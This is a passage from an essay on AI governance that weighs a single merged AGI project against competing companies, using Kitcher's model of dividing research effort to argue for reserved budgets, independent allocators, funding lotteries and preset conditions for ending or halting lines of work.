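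That authority could be a regulator instead of a project director. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that several projects could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The body could stop dangerous work without deciding which of the remaining approaches deserved support.

An unhurried project with only 70 units could also give the safer approach a full trial first, then turn to the other one if the first failed and researchers had found a way to reduce the danger. Its chance of reaching AGI could be as high as if it funded both at once with 140 units. Companies in a race cannot easily wait for one trial to end before starting the next.

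But a single Western project might still be rushed. Davidson and Hadshar think it could lead China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal the project's models. Leaders who created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. MacAskill would accept faster development at first in exchange for a larger lead and more control later. This tradeoff fails if the lead disappears or leaders don't use it.

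### What a merger ends and what it removes

A merger would end duplicated training runs and let researchers learn from failures that companies now keep secret. Rzhetsky and colleagues expect a similar benefit from publishing failed experiments in biomedicine. A director could also fund shared tools, like the protein-extraction technique in Bedessem's example.

The merger would also remove the prize that leads two of the four companies to choose the long shot. Inside a project, the director controls the promotions and computing time that researchers want. Unless she deliberately rewards work on the long shot, ambitious people will probably choose the approach she favors. The self-interest that helped Kitcher's chemists spread across approaches could then lead the project's researchers to concentrate on one.

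Davidson and Hadshar point out that teams might still race inside one project, so a merger would reduce racing less than expected. But this competition could help the division of labor. Teams competing for a prize might spread over several approaches, especially if the project paid a bonus for success with an unpopular one. The prize would have to reward solutions that passed independent safety tests, or the teams would have the same reason to cut corners that companies have now.

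These considerations do not answer Davidson and Hadshar's main objection, which is about power. A project that divided its research perfectly could still let a small group control an extremely powerful technology. Return functions measure only how likely researchers are to find an answer, so they don't account for what that group might do with the technology.

### Safeguards for a single project

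A project could keep some of the benefits of competition by limiting what its director decides. The simplest safeguard is a *reserved share* of the budget that she may not spend on the favored approach. The size of the share matters a great deal because Kitcher's return function is S-shaped. In the 140-unit example, reserving 10 percent for the long shot raises the chance of success only from 0.50 to 0.54. Reserving 25 percent raises it to 0.70, a little more than the rivals achieve with an even split. The project needs to reserve about 23 percent to match the rivals.

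Pöyhönen's simulations also support reserving some effort for independent work, but their percentages refer to people who seldom follow others, so they are a poor guide to budgets. A reserved share should also pay for specialists, because computing power is no use to an approach that nobody knows how to pursue, and staff take much longer to learn another method than a data center takes to switch to another training run.

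*Independent allocators* would decide how to use this share. The earlier calculation with five evaluators supports letting any one of them fund a project that the others would reject. Kitcher's laboratory heads are another model. The allocators should come from different institutions and have terms that the director cannot cut short, because people who owe her their jobs may all give her the same advice. MacAskill's plan would put half of the computing power in founding countries other than the United States. It gives those countries switches to shut the data centers down, but no separate say over research. Each of them could appoint an allocator.

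Allocators need to choose approaches independently, but they don't need to keep what they learn secret. Suppose the network that Hausenloy and colleagues mention had eight laboratories with 17.5 units each, four on each approach. If the laboratories shared nothing, the chance of success would be 0.44, lower than if the director put everything on the favored approach. If the four laboratories on each approach worked as one team, the chance would be 0.90. Hausenloy and colleagues also want scientists to work in separate compartments for security, which would make sharing difficult.

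Even so, sharing everything immediately may be unwise. Brackbill and Centola's groups of data scientists found better solutions when information traveled less efficiently, and Chen and colleagues' agents soon converged on the methods at the top of their leaderboard. Laboratories might reasonably compromise by sharing finished results and failures but not daily rankings.

Lotteries, which Avin tested as a way to fund projects that reviewers cannot judge, would suit the most unfamiliar proposals. Kitcher's S-shaped curve gives another reason to use them, because on that curve a small team has little chance of success. Suppose there are five long shots, and each needs 70 units to reach its maximum chance of success, which is 8 percent. The project has reserved 35 units for them. If it gives each of them seven units, as a committee might to be fair, their combined chance is about 1 percent. If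 it draws one at random and gives it all 35, the chance is 4 percent.

Avin's simulated projects are never dangerous, so an AGI project should use a lottery only to choose among proposals that have passed a safety review. It should also keep lottery grants well below the size of its largest training runs, at least until its researchers know more about what an approach can do.

Finally, the project should set *conditions for ending a line of work* before it begins. This safeguard follows from the fair trial in Kitcher's model of two theories and the tolerance for failure in the simulations by Sulik and colleagues. The 140-unit example shows why early failure is weak evidence against an approach. If the long shot has not succeeded after 14 units, the probability that it is the right approach, judged on its own record, falls only from 40 to 37 percent. After 35 units without success, it is still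 25 percent. Failure rules the approach out only after 70 units.

A condition might therefore specify how many resources the approach will get and what result it must show by the time it has used them, so that a director cannot cancel it because the favored approach looks better this year. The favored approach needs a similar condition, because otherwise its supporters can always ask for one more, larger training run.

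Signs of danger call for a different condition, since waiting for a full trial could be disastrous. Under Hausenloy and colleagues' rule, for example, building stops if researchers cannot prove a system safe. The project could also require several independent teams to all approve a system before its release. Any one team could then block a release, although a single supporter would be enough to start a line of research.
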